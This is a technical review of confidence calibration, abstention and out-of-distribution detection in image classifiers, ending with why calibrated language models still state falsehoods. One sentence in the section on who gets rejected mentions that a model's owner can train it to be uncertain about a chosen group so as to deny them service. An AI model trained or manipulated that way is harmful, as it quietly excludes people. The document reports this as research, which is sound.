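In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) at KAIST attribute poor calibration to the state of the network before training. They show that a new network, whose weights are random, can already assign high confidence to some categories although it has learned nothing. To correct this, they first train the network briefly on images of random noise with random labels, drawing new images and labels at every step. Since the labels have no relation to the images, the network can do no better than give each of the ten categories a probability of 10%. They then train the same network on real images.

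They tested this on simple networks of two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The warm-up lowered the ECE for every combination of depth and data, most of all for deep networks trained on few images. It also improved accuracy. The main experiment compared ten warmed-up networks with ten ordinary ones. The ordinary networks were clearly overconfident, while the warmed-up ones had no statistically detectable gap between average confidence and accuracy, though ten networks are too few to rule out a small gap. The warm-up also lowered confidence on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training.

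According to KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 under the title "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration". KAIST expects the method to apply to the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. The preprint gives this broad claim little support. Its networks are tiny, and Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they did not test the method in real applications or on standard benchmarks. They argue that it should carry over to any model that outputs probabilities. But the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues recorded grew late in training, when the starting point should matter least. LeNet also began from random weights and ended up far less overconfident than ResNet-110, so random weights alone can't explain the overconfidence. The preprint compares the method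 with training the same networks without a warm-up, so it doesn't show whether the warm-up improves on temperature scaling, a correction that takes a fraction of a second and needs no retraining.

### How far to trust the ECE

All these studies rely on the ECE, which has several known faults. For example, its value depends on how a researcher chooses the bins.

Suppose a classifier gives half the images a confidence of 0.82 and is right on 74% of them. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.86 and is right on 94%. With 15 equal-width bins, both halves fall into the bin between 0.80 and 0.867, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.84, so the ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the boundary at 0.85 separates the halves, and the ECE is 0.08.

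Narrower bins cause the opposite error. If a bin holds ten images and the true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy will differ from it by about ten percentage points on average. The ECE uses the absolute size of each difference, so chance errors don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE above zero. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images in 15 bins, a rough calculation gives an ECE of about 1% for such a classifier. The 1.26% left after temperature scaling may therefore be mostly noise, though the original 16.53% clearly was not. Guo and colleagues raise the same doubt about a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was below 1% before temperature scaling and slightly higher afterward. They suspect that the choice of bins or test articles may have affected the measurement.

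High accuracy also keeps the ECE low. A classifier that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than two points on average. On a collection of house-number photographs, a ResNet had an ECE of only 0.44%, but its error rate was also low, at 1.98%. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error rate was similar on harder data.

The usual ECE checks only the probability of the predicted category. If a network gives a scan probabilities of 0.60 for one disease, 0.30 for a second and 0.10 for a third, a doctor may also want to rely on the 0.30, which the ECE does not check.

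None of this overturns the main findings. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. They found the same general pattern when they repeated their analysis with other versions of the ECE, with the Brier score and with the loss. But small differences in ECE between two papers, or between two good methods, mean little.

### Other ways to score confidence

The ECE also does not measure discrimination, which abstention depends on. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the largest softmax probability to try to rank predictions better. These alternatives differ considerably in how much computation they require.

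| Confidence score | Extra training | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | None | One pass through the network |
| Repeated passes with dropout | None, if the network was built with dropout | One pass per repetition |
| Ensemble | One full training run per network | One pass per network |
| SelectiveNet | A new training run for each target coverage | One pass |
| Abstention class | A new training run | One pass |
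| Disagreement among checkpoints | None, but the engineer must save intermediate versions | One pass per saved version |

Dropout worked for Leibig and colleagues on retinal photographs, but it did much worse than the softmax score in Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on ImageNet.

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design that start from different random weights. The networks should agree where the training data settle the answer, but each may answer differently where the data do not. A user can measure this disagreement or average the networks' softmax scores. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* that users average the scores because it is hard to relate the amount of disagreement to the chance of an error.

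SelectiveNet learns to reject during training. Its shared layers feed three outputs, called heads. The first predicts a category, and the second gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept the prediction. Training minimises the average loss on accepted images, with a penalty if the share of images accepted, called coverage, falls below a target. Without the penalty, the network could achieve a low loss by accepting only a few easy images. The third head classifies every image, so the shared layers also learn from rejected images. Because the target coverage is part of the training, a clinic that wants to move from 90% coverage to 80% has to train a new network or use one optimised for 90%.

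Other methods add an abstention class to the list of categories. No training image belongs to it, so the loss must make it attractive when an image is hard. The earliest version, from 2019, maximises the average of

log[p(true category) + p(abstain)/o],

where o is a constant that the engineer chooses. With o = 4, putting all the probability on abstention earns as much as giving the true category 25%. The network therefore gains by abstaining on images where it would otherwise give the true category less than that. A later version, self-adaptive training, gradually replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own prediction, which moves the images that the network keeps getting wrong towards the abstention class.

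Rabanser's method uses checkpoints, the versions of a network that engineers often save at intervals during training. He runs a new image through the checkpoints and treats the final prediction as doubtful if earlier versions disagreed with it. Since all the checkpoints come from one training run, this avoids most of the computation an ensemble requires. The method also works when a hospital trains its network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect patients' data. Rabanser found that this noise made many other confidence scores unreliable. He reports that checkpoint disagreement matched or beat the best existing methods on several selective prediction benchmarks and retained much of an ensemble's effectiveness.

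### Do the elaborate scores beat the softmax?

The people who propose a new score are usually the first to test it, on a few image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, of which 20 contained images and 24 contained tables of the kind that banks and hospitals keep. They tuned the training settings for each method on each dataset, then measured error rates at seven levels of coverage from 99% down to 70%. The methods included SelectiveNet, ensembles and three versions of the abstention class, but not dropout or checkpoint disagreement.

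Since some datasets are harder than others, they divided each method's error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common category. A value of 0.127, for example, means that the method made 12.7% as many errors as this trivial classifier. The averages for three of the methods are given below. One of them, REG, trains a classifier on half of the training data and uses the other half to train another model to predict where the classifier will be wrong.

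| | Two categories, 99% coverage | Two categories, 70% coverage | More categories, 99% coverage | More categories, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The plain softmax score and the ensemble had the lowest average error rates of all 18 methods. With two categories they were nearly equal. With more categories the ensemble made about 8% fewer errors. This advantage was the same at 70% coverage as at 99%, where the methods reject almost nothing. This suggests that most of the gain came from more accurate predictions and very little from a better ranking of doubtful cases.

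Several elaborate methods did much worse. REG's error rate did not fall when it rejected 30% of the cases on datasets with many categories. On two-category data at 99% coverage, with only 1% of cases rejected, the abstention class of 2019 had a value of 0.615, about a quarter more errors than with the softmax score. Training a network to abstain can evidently make it a worse classifier. In 2023, other researchers proposed training a network with an abstention class or a rejection head, then ignoring that part and ranking the network's predictions by softmax. Pugnana and colleagues tested such hybrids, and none had a lower average error rate than the ordinary network with its softmax score.

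Most differences among the better methods are too small to be sure of. Pugnana and colleagues ranked all the methods and found between 8 and 14 of them statistically indistinguishable from the best, depending on the task and the coverage. The softmax ensemble always had the best average rank. The elaborate methods may have done worse because each method got only 20 tuning trials and some have more settings to tune, although a user would face the same difficulty.

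The result held when Pugnana and colleagues set a strict limit on the error rate instead of fixing the coverage in advance. Using Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold procedure, they found that another softmax method had the highest coverage. This method divides the data into parts, trains on all but one and scores the part left out, so it needs no separate examples for choosing the threshold. At the strictest limit, it accepted 56% of cases, compared with 48% for the ensemble.

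An earlier comparison, *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021), also found that ensembles do well. It tested eight training methods at the scale of ImageNet. The two best were an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks and MIMO, which trains a single network to process several images at once and give a separate prediction for each. At test time, the MIMO network receives several copies of one image, so a single pass produces several predictions with much less computation than an ensemble.

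The choice of network, where a user has one, probably matters more than the choice of score. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and found that certain Vision Transformers estimated uncertainty better than all the rest. One of them reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images with the highest scores, and 95% accuracy on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, could not reach either level of accuracy however many images it rejected. Replacing such a network and keeping the softmax score might help more than adding a trained rejection head. Neither study tests this directly, because Pugnana and colleagues mostly used one older architecture for images, and Galil and colleagues compared networks rather than methods of abstention.

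### Who gets rejected

Two methods with the same error rate can reject different cases. Pugnana and colleagues looked at seven two-category datasets in which the rarer category made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, the rarer category's share of accepted cases fell by more than half for 11 of the 18 methods. For SelectiveNet, it fell to 37.5% of its original value.

For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the system accepts its predictions for 700 patients. If the share of sick patients falls from 20% overall to 10% among those 700, then 70 of them are sick. The system has therefore referred 130 of the 200 sick patients to a doctor, and 170 of the 800 healthy ones.

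Pugnana and colleagues call this a bias against the rarer category. It may be just what a doctor wants in a clinic, but it is harder to defend when a bank's system approves one group of loan applicants immediately and makes the other wait for a manual review. Two methods in the benchmark avoided the problem by rejecting only cases whose score for the rarer category fell between a lower and an upper limit. This kept the share of the rarer category almost unchanged at every coverage. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can also cause the problem deliberately, by training the model to be uncertain about a chosen group of people and so denying them a service, while its overall accuracy remains high.

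### Calibration of the accepted predictions

When a system rejects doubtful cases, users see only the accepted predictions, often with confidence scores. Those scores can be wrong even if the classifier appears calibrated on the full test set.

Suppose a classifier labels 600 images with a confidence of 0.98 and gets 570 right, and labels another 400 with a confidence of 0.53 and gets 230 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, so overall it is neither overconfident nor underconfident. But if a clinic accepts the classifier's answers for the 600 images, their scores imply 12 errors, and there are 30. Temperature scaling can't fix both groups, because a higher temperature would lower 0.98 towards the correct 0.95 but would also lower 0.53, which is already too low. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted temperature makes the average expected loss, calculated from the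 classifier's own probabilities, equal to the average observed loss. This single constant can make the two averages match over all the held-out cases and still leave the accepted ones miscalibrated.

A low ECE on the full set limits how miscalibrated the accepted predictions can be, but the limit is looser when the system accepts a smaller share of cases (lower coverage). If the system accepts or rejects whole bins, the ECE of the accepted predictions can be as high as the overall ECE divided by the coverage. For example, if the overall ECE is 2% and the system accepts 40% of cases, the ECE of the accepted predictions can be as high as 5%.

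If a classifier is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level, rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold leaves the rest calibrated, because it keeps every case at each accepted level. Selecting predictions by a different score can make them miscalibrated. For example, suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 1,000 images and gets 800 right, and a rejection head like SelectiveNet's accepts 500 of them, including 450 correct ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the accepted predictions still have a confidence of 0.80, which understates their 90% accuracy.

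An engineer can deal with this by using the original score to decide which cases to accept, and fitting a second temperature on accepted held-out cases only to produce the probability that the user sees. This requires more labelled data than one might expect, because a good selection rule leaves few errors among the accepted cases, and with no errors the fitted temperature falls to zero. Selective recalibration, a 2024 method, also chooses which cases to reject so as to improve calibration, but its results on cell images showed that this can reduce accuracy.

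## Classifiers tested on unfamiliar data

The tests so far used images from the same collection as the training images, but the images a classifier meets in use often differ from those it was trained on. Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, give a reason why confidence scores may then fail. Training adjusts a network to lower its average loss on the training examples. A kind of image missing from those examples adds nothing to that average, so training does not constrain the probabilities the network gives it, which are a by-product of what the network learned from other images.

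### Near-certainty far from the data

For a large family of networks, the by-product is extreme confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which include standard ResNets. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The proof follows an input as it moves away from the data:

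1. As long as no unit switches between zero and passing its input on, every logit is a linear function of the input. A network has a finite number of units, so the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. Take any input and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter a region it has left, and eventually it stays in one region for good.
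3. In that last region, each logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate as α increases. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax turns this lead into a confidence approaching 100%.

If the logits of two categories grow at rates of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the gap between them is 0.5α (ignoring constants), so the confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The only exception is a tie for the highest rate, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

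Temperature scaling can't prevent this rise in confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the top logit's lead over the others, so the input only has to move twice as far to get the same confidence. A rejection threshold doesn't help either, because confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%. Hein and colleagues contrast this behavior with that of radial basis function networks, in which each training example's influence on the logits fades with distance. Far from all the examples, such a network gives every category nearly the same probability.

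The theorem lets α grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so it doesn't apply directly to images. It also doesn't show how often a network will meet a troublesome input in practice. Hein and colleagues found that training could reduce the problem. They added noise images to the training data and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalised that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with a similar error rate on the original task.

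### Blurred and distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how confidence scores change as images become more distorted. They trained ResNets on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could measure accuracy and ECE. They compared the plain softmax score with temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several methods that learn a range of plausible values for each weight.

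Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortion grew. The table gives the ECE across the distorted versions for four of the methods. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
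| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion grew. Distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the model becomes overconfident again despite the fitted temperature. Correcting this would require a higher temperature, which cannot be found from clean images alone.

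Ensembles performed best overall. To test whether this was only because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network. The larger network was no better calibrated on heavily distorted images. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

Despite its low ECE, dropout had a median Brier score of 0.754 on ImageNet, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.733, while the ensemble's was 0.667. Dropout improved calibration but lost enough in accuracy or discrimination to cancel the gain.

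The ranking of methods also depended on the data. In a test of predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% for the uncorrected network to 11.3%. The ensemble's ECE, 10.0%, was no better than the uncorrected network's, but its Brier score was better.

### New faces and new breeds

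Artificial distortions are easy to see, so a clinic might reject a badly blurred photograph. Li and Hoiem tested networks on clear, ordinary photographs of a kind missing from the training data. For example, they trained a network to classify faces as male or female using people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on people outside that range.

The error rate rose from 2.8% on the familiar ages to 14.7% on the unfamiliar ones, and the ECE rose from 1.3% to 10.9%. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, the network's average confidence fell only from about 98.5% to 96%, while its accuracy fell by 12 points. Among predictions with at least 99% confidence, which a 99% threshold would accept, the error rate was 12 times as high for the unfamiliar ages as for the familiar ones.

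Results were similar for cats and dogs of new breeds, and for new species of birds, mammals, fish and reptiles. But when the unfamiliar photographs came from a second collection gathered similarly from the same website, the ECE rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. A change of dataset does little harm to calibration if the new images closely resemble the old ones.

Temperature scaling on familiar faces cut the ECE for unfamiliar ages only from 10.9% to 8.7%, and an ensemble of ten calibrated networks reached 7.7%. Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature more for images that a separate detector scored as novel. Tuning this method on familiar images usually set the extra adjustment to zero, probably because those images had too little novelty to learn from. When they included some labelled unfamiliar faces in the tuning, the method had a lower loss than either ordinary temperature scaling or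 the ensemble tuned on the same faces.

### Inputs that belong to no known category

A cat-and-dog classifier can correctly label a dog of a breed missing from its training data, but it should reject a photograph of a pizza, because neither label is right. Researchers call the task of identifying inputs like the pizza out-of-distribution detection.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest method, which treats an input as unknown when its largest softmax probability is low. Their digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, but if real digits nearly always scored 99%, a threshold of 95% would still separate most of the noise from the digits.

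The baseline can fail badly when the unknown inputs resemble the known ones. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Another idea is to train a generative model to estimate how probable each input is, and reject the improbable ones. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles could assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

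Their own method, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier on a second collection of images that belong to none of its categories. The loss becomes

average of −log p(true category) over training images + λ × average of −[log p(1) + … + log p(K)]/K over outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when the network gives all K categories the same probability, so training pushes confidence down on the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this significantly improved the detection of other kinds of outliers, which the network had not seen in training.

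How far this generalises depends on the choice of outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the approach doesn't solve cases where the known data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. For example, random everyday photographs did little to help find defects in manufactured parts. A scratched metal part looks far more like an intact one than like an everyday photograph.

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, proved that the method can separate known from unknown inputs if the second collection contains unknown inputs similar to those the classifier will meet in use. The proof assumes that known and unknown inputs don't overlap and that the network's output changes smoothly. Under these conditions, the second collection can also contain known inputs, because the extra term lowers confidence on both kinds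 while the ordinary loss raises it only on known ones. A hospital could therefore use unlabelled scans from its own wards without sorting them first.

At a threshold with a true positive rate of 95%, the new method's false positive rate was 6.3% lower than Outlier Exposure's when the known images came from CIFAR-10, and 58.1% lower when they came from CIFAR-100. The new method had an advantage because it trained on unlabelled images from the test conditions and Outlier Exposure did not. But a hospital that already stores such images can have the same advantage.

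### When detection cannot be learned

A hospital can't collect examples of every unknown input in advance. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a method could learn to tell known from unknown inputs using training data from the known categories only. They called detection learnable if, with enough training examples, a method can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate. They derived a necessary condition for learnability and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

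Overlap is one obstacle, because no rule can always correctly classify an image that could come from either a known or an unknown category. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens one of these results by showing that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. The reason is similar to the earlier argument against guarantees for each input. The gaps between a finite number of training images could contain either more known images or unknown ones, and the training data would look the same in both cases.

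Further assumptions can make detection learnable. Suppose every unknown input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every known one. A method can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. But the method requires a distance that separates known from unknown inputs. For images, it could also require far more examples than anyone can collect, because each image consists of thousands of numbers and the examples must cover that large space closely.

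Fang and colleagues caution that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unknown input, but detectors can still do well on standard tests, where the unknown images often look very different from the known ones. A good result on one set of unknown images is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on a different set.

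### Groups that gain less from abstention

A classifier can also fail on a group of people in its training data. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, with a chest tube. A network trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested whether abstention helps in such cases, using five image and text datasets with known misleading cues.

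Abstention raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped the worst-off group less than the others. In MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, negation words are a misleading cue. When the classifier answered every question, its accuracy was 65% for the worst group and 77% for the next worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy was 75% and 95%. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the next group's therefore rose from 1.5 to 5.

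On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to identify hair colour, and the misleading cue was gender. Accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more. Within that group, the most confident predictions were more likely to be wrong, because a strong misleading cue produces high confidence in the wrong answer. Abstention removes the low-confidence predictions first, including many of the correct ones, and keeps the confident errors. Dropout scores gave similar results.

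Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. Abstention then improved accuracy for each group. But the method requires a group label for each training example, and a hospital may not know which misleading cue its network has learned.

### Have larger models reduced the problem?

Most of these experiments used networks that are old and small by today's standards. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three more recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older designs on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it, including 95 with artificial distortions.

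On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for a Vision Transformer. This differs from what Minderer and colleagues found in 2021, when the more accurate new designs were also better calibrated. But as the distortion increased, the ECE of the recent models fell while that of the older ones rose. The same happened on a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs.

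Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. ConvNeXt's average confidence on clean images was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. Suppose a distortion lowers its accuracy by 15 points and its confidence by eight. The gap then shrinks from nine points to two, even though confidence fell too little to match the drop in accuracy. If an engineer had first recalibrated the model on clean images, the same distortion would leave it overconfident by seven points. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal with EVA, whose ECE on the most severe distortions was 3.4 percentage points worse with temperature scaling than with no correction.

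The cancellation isn't the whole explanation, because confidence also rose less relative to accuracy in the recent models than in the older ones. This progress on everyday photographs did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers whether the design was old or new. The recent models also differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining and training methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the progress is due to scale.

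Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and can classify an image by matching it with written category names. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for one such model on ten specialised datasets, with no training on those tasks. The model's average accuracy was 74.3% and its average ECE was 4.4%, which is good for unfamiliar tasks, though the ECE ranged from 1.6% on a set of common objects to 9.1% on satellite images. Fine-tuning can make calibration worse. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) addresses this problem in a widely used vision-language model, whose confidence on unseen categories becomes too high after fine-tuning on others. It proposes using the original model's scores to adjust those of the fine-tuned model.

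In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a general-purpose model becomes less confident when it has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when the evidence is insufficient.

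His other figures are more encouraging. With a fixed confidence threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% when he removed frames, but the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, so the threshold worked in this test. The median did not reflect the change because enough answers near the threshold dropped below it. However, removing frames is a mild shift because the remaining frames look just like the ones the model saw before.

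### What a hospital can still check

The most direct check is to label new cases. A hospital that chose its threshold for an error rate of at most 2% could have a doctor review 200 randomly chosen predictions that the system recently accepted. If the true error rate were still 2%, the doctor would find about four errors on average, and the probability of finding ten or more would be below 1%. If the doctor does find ten or more, the hospital should stop relying on the threshold. Finding only four wouldn't confirm that the rate is still at most 2%, because the 95% upper limit would be about 4.5%.

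The sample has to come from the accepted predictions, because doctors already review the referred cases and the confident errors that Li and Hoiem found would never be referred. Jones and colleagues' results are a reason to check important groups of patients separately, with enough labelled cases in each.

Between reviews, software can monitor measures that don't require labels, such as average confidence, the share of cases accepted and the share assigned to each diagnosis. In Ortiz's test, the ten-point fall in coverage would have been a clear warning. In the face test, average confidence fell by only two or three points while errors became five times as common. A stable average is therefore only weak evidence that errors haven't increased, and a change in the average doesn't show how many more there are.

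If the hospital finds a problem when it checks the labels, it can use them to fit a new temperature, choose a new threshold or repeat the conformal calibration. Li and Hoiem recommend collecting a small validation set from a different source before deployment. In their tests, raising the temperature above the value fitted on familiar images generally improved the probabilities for unfamiliar images and did little harm to those for familiar ones. But if wrong predictions for new patients get confidence scores as high as correct ones, recalibration won't be enough, and the hospital will need to retrain the network on such patients or send them all to a doctor.

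## Why a calibrated text generator can still state falsehoods

A classifier's confidence score refers to a definite event: the predicted category is the right one. A language model assigns its probabilities to something else. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software usually draws one at random from that distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

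P(w(1) … w(n)) = P(w(1)) × P(w(2) | w(1)) × … × P(w(n) | w(1) … w(n − 1))

This product is the probability that the model will produce exactly those words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to a huge collection of existing text. The model learns which sentences people are likely to write, and those sentences can be false.

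*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a model makes up such sentences, nearly all will be false, because there are far more possible combinations of people, meals and restaurants than actual lunches.

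Length alone can also make a true sentence improbable. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a true 20-token sentence has a probability of about one in a million, while a false three-token sentence has a probability of 12.5%.

### Four wordings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Scotland, an example that Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) use in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*. The model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of five replies: "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", "Edinburgh", "Edinburgh is the capital" and "Glasgow". The four replies that name Edinburgh have a combined probability of 0.8, but a user who treated the probability of the sentence as a confidence score would see 0.2 whichever reply the model gave.

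If the probabilities change slightly, to 0.24 for "Glasgow" and 0.19 for each of the four replies that name Edinburgh, the most probable reply is wrong, even though Edinburgh still has 76% of the total probability.

Recovering the 80% requires deciding which replies mean the same thing. This is the idea behind semantic entropy, which a later section describes. The total also depends on more than the model. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that people phrase the same question in different ways, from a full sentence to "capital scotland", and that the software can apply a temperature to the token probabilities before drawing from them. In their view, changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model.

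### Calibration of words, answers and claims

A language model can be calibrated over tokens, so that the tokens it gives a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time. This has little to do with whether the text it generates is true. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models, older models that predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in this way but mostly produce gibberish.

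For questions with short answers, calibration can be defined as it is for a classifier, using the total probability of an answer across all its wordings as the confidence score. Multiple-choice exams make this easy to check because each answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining.

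Confidence in a long text can refer to each claim or to the text as a whole. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the biography contains one false claim on average and has only a 36% chance of being error-free. Confidence of 95% in each claim and 36% in the whole biography would therefore both be correct. If the model has confused two people with the same name, many claims may be false together, and the chance of an error-free text can't be calculated from the claims' individual probabilities alone.

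Even the number of claims is partly a matter of choice. The statement that someone ate at a restaurant last Tuesday implies that she has eaten there at some point, so a checker could count it as one claim or two. For a long text, a user would need a rule for dividing the text into claims and a confidence score for each claim.

### From generating text to recognising errors

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why a model that predicts text well would produce falsehoods even when its training data contain none. They compare the task of generating valid text with the task of classifying texts as valid or not.

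They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. All the training texts are valid. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates is an error. For the classification task, half of the test texts come from the training distribution and half are errors, drawn with equal probability. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

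error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts. To find δ, take all the texts above the threshold and compare their total probability under the model with their total under the training distribution. The difference is δ.

For example, suppose the only possible texts are statements that one of 1,000 people was born on one of 365 dates, which gives 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. The training distribution mentions each person equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads a probability of 1/1,000 evenly over the 365 dates, so each statement about them has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

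The classifier correctly rejects every false statement, but it also rejects the true statements about those 200 people. Those true statements make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give the 800 learned statements a total probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The term |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. By the theorem, the error rate must therefore be at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

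### Why the bound holds

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error. Errors make up half of the test and are weighted equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts a text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that weight. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

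The classifier can also mistakenly reject a valid text. Let b be the share of the training distribution that falls below the threshold. These texts come from the valid half of the test, so they add b/2 to the misclassification rate. The model gives the texts below the threshold a total probability that differs from b only by δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. The model must therefore give errors a probability of at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

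The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with questions about dates. For a yes-or-no question, the term is so large that the bound is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The term δ measures a form of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gives the texts above the threshold too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and shrinking the others to compensate would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as this number moves away from 1. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the slope, and so δ, is zero at a minimum of the loss.

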